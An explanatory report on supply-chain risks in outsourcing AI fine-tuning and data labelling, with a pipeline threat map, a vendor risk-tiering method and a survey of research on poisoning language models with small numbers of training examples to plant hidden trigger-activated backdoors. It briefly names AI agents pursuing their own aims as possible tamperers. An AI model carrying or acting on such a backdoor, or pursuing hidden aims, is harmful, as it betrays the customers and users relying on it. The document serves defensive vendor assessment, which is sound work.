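# Supply-chain risks in outsourced fine-tuning and data curation for AI models, and how to assess vendors

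## What is outsourced when a model is customised

Most organisations that put a language model into a product start with a base model that another organisation has already trained on a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data until it does a particular job well. Much of the work goes to outside firms, which collect and label the data, supply the base model or run the training on their own machines. Supply-chain risk is the chance that one of these firms, one of its employees or an intruder copies what the firm has received or alters what it returns.

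The customer is the organisation that pays for the work and will use or sell the resulting model. A vendor is any outside firm that supplies the customer with data, labels, a model or a training service. A subcontractor is a firm or person that the vendor hires to do part of the job. In the data business, subcontractors do a large share of the work.

### From base model to product

Composer 2, a model for writing software, is a useful example because the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes at length how Cursor made it. Cursor sells a code editor with a built-in AI assistant.

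Cursor first had to choose a base model. Its researchers tested candidates on how well they predicted the company's own code, what they knew about programming and how well they kept track of changing state. They also considered how efficiently each would run. They chose Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It has 1.04 trillion weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned) and uses 32 billion of them at a time. Moonshot publishes the weights, so others can download them. Customers often download such models from a hub, a site where developers post models and datasets; Hugging Face is the best known. According to a Moonshot statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, Cursor instead used Kimi K2.5 through the hosted platform of Fireworks AI, a firm that trains and runs open models for other companies.

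Cursor then continued the base model's general training on a large mix of text, mostly code, and ended with a short phase of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with a good answer, and training adjusts the weights to bring the model's output closer to that answer. Many customers pay a data vendor to collect or write these examples. Scale AI (2026), a long-established vendor, says that many of the major AI laboratories use its data and that its newer customers include BP and Mayo Clinic.

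Data vendors may also curate the data, which means selecting, cleaning, labelling and ranking it. Anyone who can change the proportions of a data mix can change the model without altering any documents. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, gives the example of a mix with 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums.

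Many models also go through preference training, in which a person reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. This mark is called a preference label. In the classic method, a second model learns from many of these labels to score answers, and the main model then trains to produce answers that score well. Labellers therefore influence the model's behaviour without writing its answers. Mercor, a vendor that began as a hiring platform, supplies people for this work. They are often specialists in software engineering, law or medicine, who rate a model's answers or teach it a better approach, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Its competitor Surge AI concentrates on expert preference data, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂*.

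The heavier work on Composer 2 was reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Each of Cursor's tasks consists of a codebase, a sealed-off environment to run it in and a written request. The model attempts each task several times, editing files and running commands, and each attempt is rewarded for correct, concise and well-built code. Cursor added smaller rewards for style and communication, and penalties for habits such as starting a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Customers can buy such tasks ready-made. Snorkel AI sells datasets and practice environments for which human experts devise the scenarios, tasks and grading rubrics, its chief executive told Reuters in CNA's *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* (2026). Whoever writes a rubric decides what counts as success, and Fireworks AI notes that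 reinforcement learning amplifies whatever signal it gets, including a wrong one.

A fine-tuning provider is a vendor that runs further training on an existing model for the customer. Fireworks did part of this job for Cursor. It says it supplied the system that ran the practice sessions on three or four clusters around the world, and that it kept the model's weights in sync between them by sending compressed updates instead of full copies. Cursor avoided having to build such a system, but nearly current copies of its unreleased model sat on a vendor's infrastructure during training. Other customers hand over more of the work, and only upload a dataset through the provider's interface and test the resulting model.

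Cursor adjusted all of the model's weights during reinforcement learning. That is expensive, and many customers instead train an adapter, a small file of added weights that changes a base model without replacing it. LoRA, a widely used type of adapter, keeps a large table of weights *W* fixed, learns two thin tables, *B* and *A*, and adds their product, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million weights. If the thin tables are 16 wide, together they hold 131,072, less than 1% of that. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) count full-weight training, adapter training and preference training as fine-tuning, but not changes to the prompt alone, because fine-tuning updates a model's parameters.

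Someone has to test the model before release. Cursor built its own test, CursorBench, from its engineers' real sessions. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two common public tests, and Composer 2 scored 61.3. Vendors also sell evaluation. Mercor (2026) advertises that it builds evaluation criteria. In a post reproduced in NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026), its chief executive, Brendan Foody, says it has produced both tests and training data "for every frontier lab". A customer that buys training data and tests from the same firm has no independent check on either.

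A vendor may deliver a file of weights, an adapter or only an address to which the customer's software sends requests. Downstream users may know very little about what they have received. Cursor launched Composer 2 without naming Kimi K2.5 as its base model, and within hours a developer found the name in an internal identifier that the service returned. Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* (2026) reports that a Cursor executive then said about a quarter of the total training compute went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. The arrangement was authorised, and a co-founder called the omission "a miss", but users had no straightforward way to learn whose model they were running.

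### The size of the business

Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November 2026, double its valuation a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Fireworks AI reached a valuation of $17.5 billion in July, according to its announcement, *Fireworks Raises a $1.5 Billion Series D* (2026). The most recent revenue figure for Scale AI is a Forbes projection cited in Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs*. The figures below come from the firms or from press estimates.

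| Vendor | What it sells | Figure | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Experts' answers, ratings and tests | $3 billion a year in gross sales, at the pace of the latest month; over 100 customers | Brendan Foody, chief executive (NDTV) |
| Scale AI | Training data and AI applications | Revenue projected to pass $1 billion in 2026 | Forbes (Livemint) |
| Surge AI | Expert preference data | Valuation of about $24 billion | Forbes estimate (NDTV) |
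| Snorkel AI | Datasets and practice environments | Over $350 million a year, at the current pace | The company (CNA) |
| Fireworks AI | Training and running of open models | Over $1 billion a year, at the current pace | The company (Fireworks AI) |

Mercor's $3 billion figure is one month's gross sales, $250 million, multiplied by twelve, and contractors reportedly receive 60 to 70% of what Mercor bills, as Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* notes. At that share, Mercor would keep roughly $0.9 to $1.2 billion a year. 茄子 gives actual revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models.

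Mercor employs around 400 full-time staff and pays contractors more than $4 million a day, according to Outlook Business. A customer that signs with Mercor is in practice entrusting its material to a large and changing group of people it did not choose.

The buyers are changing too. Fireworks lists Uber, Shopify and Geico among the companies that train and run their own models on its platform, and Mercor's fundraising documents name Citi. Such firms may never have had to assess a data vendor before.

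### Disclosure and tampering

Handing work to a vendor creates risks of disclosure and tampering. Disclosure means that someone sees training data, weights or methods that they should not. Methods can leak through labellers' instructions, which show what the developer is trying to improve, and through grading rubrics, which show what it regards as good. Tampering means that someone changes the data, the labels or the model.

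Breaches at both fine-tuning providers and data vendors have raised concerns about the disclosure of customers' confidential information. After the breach at Mercor in spring 2026, Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, cited unconfirmed reports that customers' datasets and details of secret projects had leaked. Fireworks listed model weights and datasets among the data exposed that autumn, Inc. Russia reported. Disclosure can also be a risk without a breach, because a competitor may own a large share of the vendor that reads a laboratory's labelling instructions. When Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI in 2025, several of Scale's longtime customers, including Meta's rivals, stopped working with it.

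The two harms, disclosure and tampering, call for different evidence. A log of who opened a file helps to assess disclosure, but other evidence is needed to show that nobody altered the file. After an intrusion in July 2026, Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, and separately reported that it had found no evidence of tampering, in a notice quoted in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

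Data theft can also lead to tampering. In October 2026 an intruder used a key exposed at Fireworks to copy data belonging to Cursor, found passwords in it and eventually planted an altered extension in Cursor's marketplace, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026). The extension was ordinary software, though, and tampering with a model works differently.

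### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Suppose a chain of garden shops commissions a model to answer customers' questions. A contractor at the data vendor slips in some extra training examples in which the shopper mentions a blue wheelbarrow and the answer is correct but written in rhyming couplets. The model can learn to reply in plain prose to most questions and to rhyme when a blue wheelbarrow comes up. The company tests it on a thousand ordinary questions, gets only plain prose answers, and puts it on the website.

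Slipping in the examples is poisoning, the deliberate alteration of training data or labels to change what a model learns. The rhyming is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, here the blue wheelbarrow. An attacker could use the same method to make a model produce insecure code or false safety advice instead of couplets.

A trigger can be a long text template, a topic, or a cue that carries over from one language to another. Li and colleagues, who list these types, conclude that a trigger is better understood as a conditional pattern than as a single string. A customer who searches the data for strange words would miss most of these triggers.

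Not all tampering depends on a trigger. An attacker may want the model to refuse fewer harmful requests in general. Li and colleagues call this broad shift "safety alignment drift", and their experiments show that entirely benign training examples can also weaken the safety behaviour of an instruction-tuned model. A customer who finds such a weakness therefore cannot conclude from it that anyone meant harm.

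### Why tampering differs from a software fault

One task in CursorBench is a good example of an ordinary software fault. A program retried a failed operation and succeeded on the second attempt, but still reported failure. The logs were full of unrelated warnings. The cause was version 0.20.2 of esbuild, a tool that converts code from one form to another. It mishandled a single keyword, so an old error survived from one attempt to the next. Finding such a fault takes skill, but an engineer can then name the tool and the version, point to the converted lines and replace them.

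The rhyming backdoor has no specific location in the model. The Coalition for Secure AI explains that a model's knowledge is spread across its weights, so an attacker no longer needs to target particular code or memory locations. Training on the wheelbarrow examples changes a great many weights slightly, and the honest examples change many of the same weights in the same run. When training has adjusted all the weights, comparing the model before and after is therefore little help in separating malicious changes from legitimate ones. A checksum, the short fingerprint engineers use to confirm that a file is intact, can only show whether the file has changed since the checksum was computed, so it will still match if the tampering took place during training.

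Even developers who train a model honestly often learn about side effects by watching what the model does. During reinforcement learning, Cursor's researchers noticed that their model had started to leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal and ignore its other tools. They added rewards to correct these habits. The researchers could see the habits in the model's normal work, but a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears.

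Training scripts, software libraries and data-cleaning programs are all code, so they can still be inspected in the ordinary way. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that one compromised Python package could silently modify the training data. A reviewer can find and remove that package, but removing it does not repair a model already trained on the altered data.

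## Mapping where tampering can enter

A customer can rarely find an alteration by looking at a model's weights, so it helps to know in advance who could make one. The first task is to map the pipeline, listing every step from raw data to running model and everyone with access to each step. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance co-signed by agencies from seven other countries, tells organisations to identify subcontractors as well as suppliers. The list can get long. In an example from OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from a software security non-profit, a model is fine-tuned on data from one source, the developer of its base model claims to have used data from two more, and another vendor labelled the data from one of those two. The customer may have a contract with only one of these parties.

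For each step, the customer should note who has write access and could tamper by adding, changing or deleting something, and who has read access and could disclose what they see. The customer should also note what trace a change would leave, such as a log entry, a checksum that no longer matches or an annotator's identifier next to a label. If a change would leave no trace, the customer has to rely on limiting access beforehand or testing afterwards.

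### The entry points

Anyone can post text to a public forum or code repository, and that text may end up in a training set. According to *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), an attacker who posts poisoned text controls only a small part of the data and does not know whether or when anyone will collect it. Some public datasets make the attack easier because they list web addresses instead of storing the content. Whoever controls one of those addresses can replace the content after the dataset's compilers have checked it, and a customer will notice only if the compilers published a checksum for each item. Companies that train on their own users' input have a similar problem. In an example from OWASP, fake accounts post positive reviews so that a system recommends certain products more often.

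When a customer buys a dataset, the vendor's employees and anyone who supplied the data to them can change the content before delivery. The vendor can also read all of it and may keep a copy. A checksum sent with the files detects only changes made after it was computed, so any evidence of earlier changes will be in the vendor's version history. The map should also include filters. Zingg and colleagues cite research in which attackers who knew how a filter worked could write poisoned data that passed it, so the customer should note who can read the filter's rules as well as who can edit them.

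Annotators write answers and labels, and they read the customer's instructions and any source material the work requires. The experimental study *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) notes that adversaries could infiltrate the external contractors from whom developers gather fine-tuning data. A malicious answer can look like any other line in the delivered file. The customer can trace it to a person only if the vendor records who wrote each item and delivers that record with the data.

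Attackers can also tamper with preference labels. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarises an attack called RankPoison, in which researchers reversed some rankings, as a dishonest annotator might. The resulting model gave unusually long answers whenever a request began with a trigger word. Both answers in a pair can be harmless, so searching the text for suspicious content may find nothing. Having a second person rank the same pair could expose the reversal.

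Some fine-tuning data comes from another language model. For example, Zingg and colleagues report that Nvidia's data for teaching its Nemotron models mathematics and coding consists largely of model-written answers. Whoever chooses the model and writes its prompts controls such data directly. The model's developer also influences the data indirectly, because a model that learns from another can inherit its traits. If the developer also hosts the model, it may be able to read the prompts, which can contain the customer's material. The finished text seldom shows which model wrote it, so the vendor should record the model's name, its version and the prompts. Annotators may also paste in chatbot answers without telling anyone, which makes the vendor's records wrong.

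Between steps, data sits in storage or travels over a network, where administrators and engineers may be able to read and change it. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, groups insiders with outsiders who have stolen a developer's credentials, since either could alter fine-tuning data in the cloud. Overwriting a stored file directly also bypasses the checks in the application that normally edits it, so the Coalition for Secure AI recommends logging every write. Storage and transfer are probably the easiest entry points to protect. A checksum computed before a transfer and compared on arrival reveals any change made in between, unless the attacker can replace the checksum too.

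The developer of a base model can train anything into it before release. Someone else can upload an altered copy under the same name, though comparing its checksum with the original's would reveal the swap. Adapters need a separate entry on the map because a malicious one leaves the base weights unmodified, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes, so their checksum still matches. The tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces that a model processes, also needs its own entry because an altered one can split dangerous strings differently.

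Code that comes with a base model can expose a customer's training data to the model's developer, who would normally see none of it. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of the top 60 text-generation models on Hugging Face require the user to run such code. It also shows that malicious code can make a model memorise passwords and similar secrets from private training data, even on a machine with no outside connection. The attacker later retrieves the secrets by querying the finished model.

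Training also depends on many other software packages. Their maintainers can change them, and they run in the same environment as the real data and weights. A changed package is easier to trace than most tampering, but only if someone recorded exactly which versions ran.

Whoever operates the training job can usually read the data and the weights, and can change the settings. Zingg and colleagues explain that attackers can poison a model even with clean data, by manipulating which items it trains on or in what order. The Coalition for Secure AI describes how an insider could alter a checkpoint (a saved copy of the half-trained model) and force the run to restart from it. An unexplained restart might appear in the job log, but it would not be visible in the finished weights. Repeating the training would not show whether someone had tampered with the run either, because two runs of the same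 code on the same data are very unlikely to produce identical weights.

The last entry point is delivery. The provider sends the weights or an adapter, often with configuration files and templates that wrap each request and answer. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, used only these surrounding files, not the weights, to change what users saw. The checksums should therefore cover every file. A customer that receives only an address for sending requests has no files to check, and the provider can replace the model behind that address at any time.

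### Who might make the change

Zingg and colleagues distinguish an outsider who plants poison, a malicious insider and a developer that is itself the adversary. A customer that outsources work also has to consider intruders, subcontractors and honest people who make mistakes.

| Actor | Where they can act | Controls that help | Controls that miss them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who controls a source | Public pages, shared models and adapters, software packages | Approved sources, early checksums, filters | The vendor's staff vetting and login rules |
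| Outsider who breaks into a vendor | Wherever the stolen account reaches | Strong logins, narrow access, write logs | Background checks, contract penalties |
| Malicious employee | The steps that their job covers, and any left open by mistake | Review by a second person, narrow access | Strong logins, since the account is genuine |
| Subcontractor | The data and labels that it handles | Duplicate labelling by another firm | Screening that covers only the vendor's own staff |
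| Careless worker | The steps that their job covers | Clear instructions, duplicate labelling, format checks | Background checks |
| The vendor itself | Everything that it handles | Checks that the customer or another firm runs | The vendor's internal controls |

The last row, in which the vendor itself is the adversary, is easy to overlook. An employee who wants to tamper has to get past code review, data audits, access restrictions and pre-release tests, but a malicious vendor's managers can waive the review, grant the access and edit the log. So a vendor that answers a question about tampering by describing its internal access rules has addressed the risk from employees and intruders, but not the risk from the vendor itself.

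Sabotage would put a vendor's business at risk, and most vendors have little reason to attempt it. Smaller deceptions are more tempting. A data vendor could charge for expert answers and deliver chatbot text. Zingg and colleagues also note that a company offering a model only through its own servers can serve a different model from the one it advertises.

Employees and contractors have other motives. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists personal grievances, ideology, and espionage or sabotage for a foreign power. It adds that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as people working with a state intelligence service. A labelling firm with thousands of short-term contractors is unlikely to do better. Most customers will be more concerned with ordinary dishonesty, which a second reviewer helps guard against unless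 the reviewer colludes with the first worker.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on tampering with advanced AI systems, also counts AI agents that pursue their own aims among the threats. An agent can change whatever its account permits, so the map should list accounts used by software as well as those used by people.

Finding poisoned data does not show who put it there. A developer can plausibly say that the data arrived in that state, and Zingg and colleagues consider it hard to prove otherwise. A customer can narrow down where the tampering happened by keeping a copy and a checksum of the data at each handover. If the copy from the data vendor is clean and the copy at the fine-tuning provider is not, the change happened in between or at the provider.

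### An insurer's map

To see how the map works, suppose an insurer wants a model that reads home and motor claims and drafts decisions. It orders 100,000 question-and-answer pairs from a data vendor and supplies old claim files, with names removed, as source material. The vendor subcontracts the writing to an annotation firm, whose 125 annotators write 800 pairs each. A fine-tuning provider then trains an adapter on an open base model. The insurer runs the resulting model on its own servers, and a claims handler reads each draft before a decision goes out. The job includes no preference labels, so they don't appear on the map.

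| Step | Who can write | Who can read | Trace of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old claim files | Insurer's claims staff | Insurer, data vendor, annotation firm | Difference from the insurer's original |
| Writing the pairs | Annotators, and anyone whose text they copy | Both data firms | Annotator's identifier, if the firm records it |
| Review and filtering | Data vendor's reviewers and engineers | Data vendor | Data vendor's version history |
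| Storage and transfer | Administrators, anyone with a stolen login | The same people | Checksum mismatch, write log |
| Base model | Its developer, anyone who controls the download page | Public | Checksum mismatch after a swap; none for a change before release |
| Training code | Provider's engineers, package maintainers | Provider; the code itself can read the training data | Difference between versions |
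| Training job | Provider's engineers and administrators | The same people | Provider's job log; none in the adapter |
| Delivery | Provider, anyone with access to the transfer folder | The same people | Checksum mismatch in the adapter, templates or settings |

Suppose an annotator's brother runs a car repair garage. The annotator could name the garage in 300 of his 800 pairs and write answers that approve its bills in full. Those pairs would make up only 0.3% of the dataset, but Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with up to 13 billion weights. The data vendor's login rules would not stop him, because writing pairs is his job. A reviewer might notice how often the garage appears, especially if the pairs carry annotator identifiers and the reviewer sorts by them.

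The insurer has no contract with the annotation firm, although the firm's staff write all the pairs and read the claim files. Many of the traces of tampering are also in records that a vendor or subcontractor keeps. Those records can help identify a dishonest employee, but a dishonest vendor could alter them. The insurer is better protected if it receives copies of the logs during the work than if it asks for them after something has gone wrong.

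### Sorting vendors into risk tiers

Few customers can examine every vendor equally closely. OWASP leaves it to risk management to decide when a supplier needs deeper checks, and the map provides most of the information needed for that decision. A simple method is to ask two questions about each vendor and score each answer from one to three.

| Points | What can this vendor change or see? | What happens if the model is wrong on purpose? |
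|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only items that the customer can read in full before use, and nothing confidential | Inconvenience that is easy to put right |
| 2 | More data than the customer can read, or confidential material | Lost money or unfair treatment that someone will probably notice and can reverse |
| 3 | The weights, or the code and machines that produce them | Injury, or large losses before anyone notices |

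A total of five or six puts the vendor in tier 1, which calls for the closest scrutiny. Four points mean tier 2, and two or three mean tier 3.

The words "on purpose" matter because ordinary errors are a poor guide to the damage an attacker could do. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker's interests. They consider sabotage fairly easy to detect because it lowers test scores. A subverted model may do well on every routine test and fail only in cases where failure benefits someone. For the second question, the customer should therefore consider who would gain from a wrong answer and in which cases.

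In the insurer's case, that could be a garage that inflates its bills, or someone who wants the insurer to reject valid claims from a particular group. A handler reads each draft and the insurer can reopen a decision, so the second question scores two. The data vendor also scores two on access, because it sees claim files and delivers more pairs than the insurer can read, so its total is four points and it belongs in tier 2. The fine-tuning provider produces the adapter on its own machines, so it scores three on access and belongs in tier 1.

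If the insurer later lets the model settle claims without a handler, the second score rises to three and both vendors are in tier 1. Human review can also weaken without a formal decision, because a handler who has approved hundreds of correct drafts may stop reading them closely. The insurer should therefore score its vendors again whenever its use of the model changes.

The method's second question covers only tampering, so a firm that labels medical records for a trivial product could end up in tier 3 even though a leak would do serious harm. A sensible fix is to place any vendor that holds data this sensitive in at least tier 2. The points give only a rough ranking, so a customer with good reason to distrust a vendor should move it up regardless of its total.

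Subcontractors should start in the same tier as the vendor that hired them, and move down only if the map shows that they have less access. The annotation firm stays in tier 2. The developer of the open base model scores three on access, like the fine-tuning provider, but it has no contract with the insurer, so the insurer cannot audit it or demand its logs. The insurer has to rely on choosing the model carefully and testing what it downloads.

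## Poisoned data and labels

The annotator whose brother runs a garage could slip about 300 bad pairs into the insurer's 100,000. Researchers have trained models to test whether so few bad examples can change them. In most of these experiments, the attacker controls some of the data but has no access to the base model, the training code or the settings. A data vendor, or one person working for it, is in much the same position.

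### The 250-document result

Until 2025, studies of poisoned pretraining (the general training that produces a base model) usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text. Larger models train on more text, so the attacker would need more documents, and the danger seemed to shrink as models grew. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch.

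The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per weight (a token is a word or part of a word), so the largest models were trained on roughly 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount, to separate the effect of the amount of clean data from the effect of model size. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times.

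The poisoned documents taught a simple backdoor: write gibberish after a certain trigger phrase. The researchers measured it by perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for random text. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(tokenᵢ) ),

where *p*(tokenᵢ) is the probability that a language model assigns to each token, given the ones before it. Each trained model continued 300 clean excerpts, once with the trigger and once without. A rise in perplexity of more than 50 meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed.

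The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack still worked on the largest model, where the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller, but its effect varied between models. In the curves Anthropic published with its own account of the study, the rise in perplexity ends at about 240 for the smallest model and at roughly 400 to 500 for the others.

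Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning, which is closer to what customers buy. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, and the number of poisoned examples again decided the outcome. The researchers fitted a formula to their results, with *β* for the number of poisoned examples and *n* for the size of the whole set:

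success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

With 20 poisoned examples, the formula gives 61% for a set of 1,000 and 49% for a set of 100,000. With 50, it gives about 86% for both. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same points, so this one describes only their runs.

The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the model switch from English to German in more than 80% of triggered cases, whether the training set held 1,000 or 100,000 examples. The number also depended on the learning rate, a customer setting that controls how far each example moves the model's weights. Passing 80% took 90 poisoned examples at the lowest rate they tried and 20 at the highest.

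Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The limit on size is serious because Kimi K2.5, Cursor's base model, has about 80 times as many weights as the largest model in the study. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that writing gibberish on cue is far from following a complex plan for stealing data, so the 250-document result makes such an attack more plausible but does not prove that it would work.

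### Later tests of the result

At least one careful test has supported the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but it did not support the figure of 250. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to make hidden tool calls, which are requests that an AI agent sends to other software. Its 161 runs used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. The paper counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. Success showed no steady trend as the poisoned share rose, but no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up almost half of the data.

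At the other extreme, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports about 50% attack success with only 19 poisoned examples in a set of roughly 550. The adapter's accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% throughout, so a customer's usual tests would not have distinguished a backdoored adapter from a clean one. The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs evidently depends on the model, the settings and the behaviour, and no experiment has yet found a limit that a customer could treat as safe.

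For general damage, the share still counts. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a chosen fraction *ε* of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, *Δ*, roughly followed

*Δ* ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*,

where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and on how long it has trained. Careless work by a vendor is therefore a matter of percentages, but a hidden backdoor may need only a small number of examples, however large the delivery.

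Researchers also disagree about whether later training removes a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of a fine-tuning run, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. In another test, about 100 corrective examples cut the success rate of the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. But those examples paired German questions with English answers, the opposite of the hidden behaviour, so a customer could write them only after guessing what the backdoor does.

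In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), by contrast, researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic pretrained models with up to 4 billion weights on poisoned data, then put them through clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. A backdoor that made an agent issue an attacker's command survived all three stages in the two larger models. A second way of presenting the poison produced a much weaker backdoor. The poisoned models never issued the command on a standard set of ordinary requests, and those with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

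The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *新研究发现AI模型规模越大越易被预训练数据投毒，干净数据后训练难清除后门* (2026) reports a 92.7% success rate for the largest model, with 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned. According to the article, the researchers drew 32 answers to each triggered request and counted a success if any of them contained the command. If the answers were independent, a model that issued the command only about 8% of the time would reach the same score. That rate would still be serious in an agent that runs thousands of jobs a day, but the 92.7% figure does not show that the command appears in almost every answer.

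### Instruction data from a third party

Most customers never pretrain a model, and the data they receive from a vendor is instruction data, the examples used for supervised fine-tuning. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack by a third-party data provider who can contribute a small part of this data but has no access to the training process. The poisoned examples teach the model a hidden behaviour that is triggered by the emotional tone of a request. With 364 poisoned instructions, 1% of the set, four models of about 7 billion weights each learned the behaviour, and the attack succeeded in more than 98% of tests.

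The attack still had a high success rate after the researchers filtered out suspicious words, grouped similar samples to look for odd clusters and trained the model further on clean data. Comparing the model's choice of words with that of a clean model built for the same task did help, but few customers will have such a model. The trigger is a concern for an insurer because claimants are often angry, so an angry message would not seem strange.

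Poisoning works better when the attacker targets the part of the data that teaches the behaviour they want to change. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), 4,500 of the 24,500 fine-tuning examples taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those refusals, or 90 examples, made the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It still refused almost all harmful requests without the trigger. The 90 examples made up less than 0.4% of the fine-tuning set.

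Subtler aims are harder to achieve. *PoisonForge* (2026) covers attacks that make a model insert a chosen item, such as a particular year or name, into its answers on one kind of task. Average success over 12 models ranged from 21% to 58%, depending on the configuration, and fell as the answers grew longer. In one test, ten poisoned examples mentioned only seven different years, but the models produced an average of 39 years from the attacker's list of 56. They had learned the category, so searching their answers for the years in the poisoned examples would have missed most of the result. With names, the models mainly repeated the two or three they had seen.

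Earlier work had already suggested that a small number of poisoned examples can change a model's behavior. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Wan and colleagues in which about 100 poisoned instructions gave chosen words a negative slant. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) describes another experiment, in which poisoning 0.1% of the data raised the rate of negative answers from zero to 40%.

| Study | What the model learned | Poisoned examples | Size of the whole set | Success with the trigger |
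|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | Wrong classification | 19 | About 550 | About 50% |
| Souly and colleagues | Switching to German | 50 to 90 | 1,000 to 100,000 | Over 80% |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Complying with harmful requests | 90 | 24,500 | Over 90% |
| Liu and colleagues | A reply that the attacker chose | 364 | About 36,400 | Over 98% |
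| *SilentCall* | Hidden tool calls | About 1,000 | About 1,800 to 4,200 | At least 90% in many runs |

The studies used different models and definitions of success, so the rows are not directly comparable, but they show why a percentage limit on errors is weak protection. If the insurer's contract allows errors in 1% of the pairs, the vendor can deliver 1,000 bad pairs without breaching it, as many as the most demanding attack in the table required.

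### Dishonest preference labels

Preference labels seem to be harder to exploit, although the evidence is older and thinner. In 2023 Rando and Tramèr poisoned such labels to try to create a universal backdoor, a trigger that would make the model comply with any harmful request. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) summarises their results, saying that the attack failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned. The labels reach the main model only through the scoring model, where a weak signal may get lost.

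If a firm's 125 annotators share the work equally, 5% of the labels is more than six people's work. One dishonest annotator could not corrupt that many, but a manager with permission to edit the file could, and so could the vendor itself.

The 5% figure also needs caution because, as Souly and colleagues point out, earlier studies of this stage often reported only the poisoned share and did not vary the amount of clean data. Such a result doesn't show whether the attack needs 5% of any dataset or a fixed number of labels, which would be a far smaller share of a large dataset. Later researchers have also moved on to direct preference optimisation, which trains the main model on the ranked pairs without a separate scoring model. A benchmark by Fu and colleagues, cited by Souly and colleagues, found that attacks on this method are feasible too.

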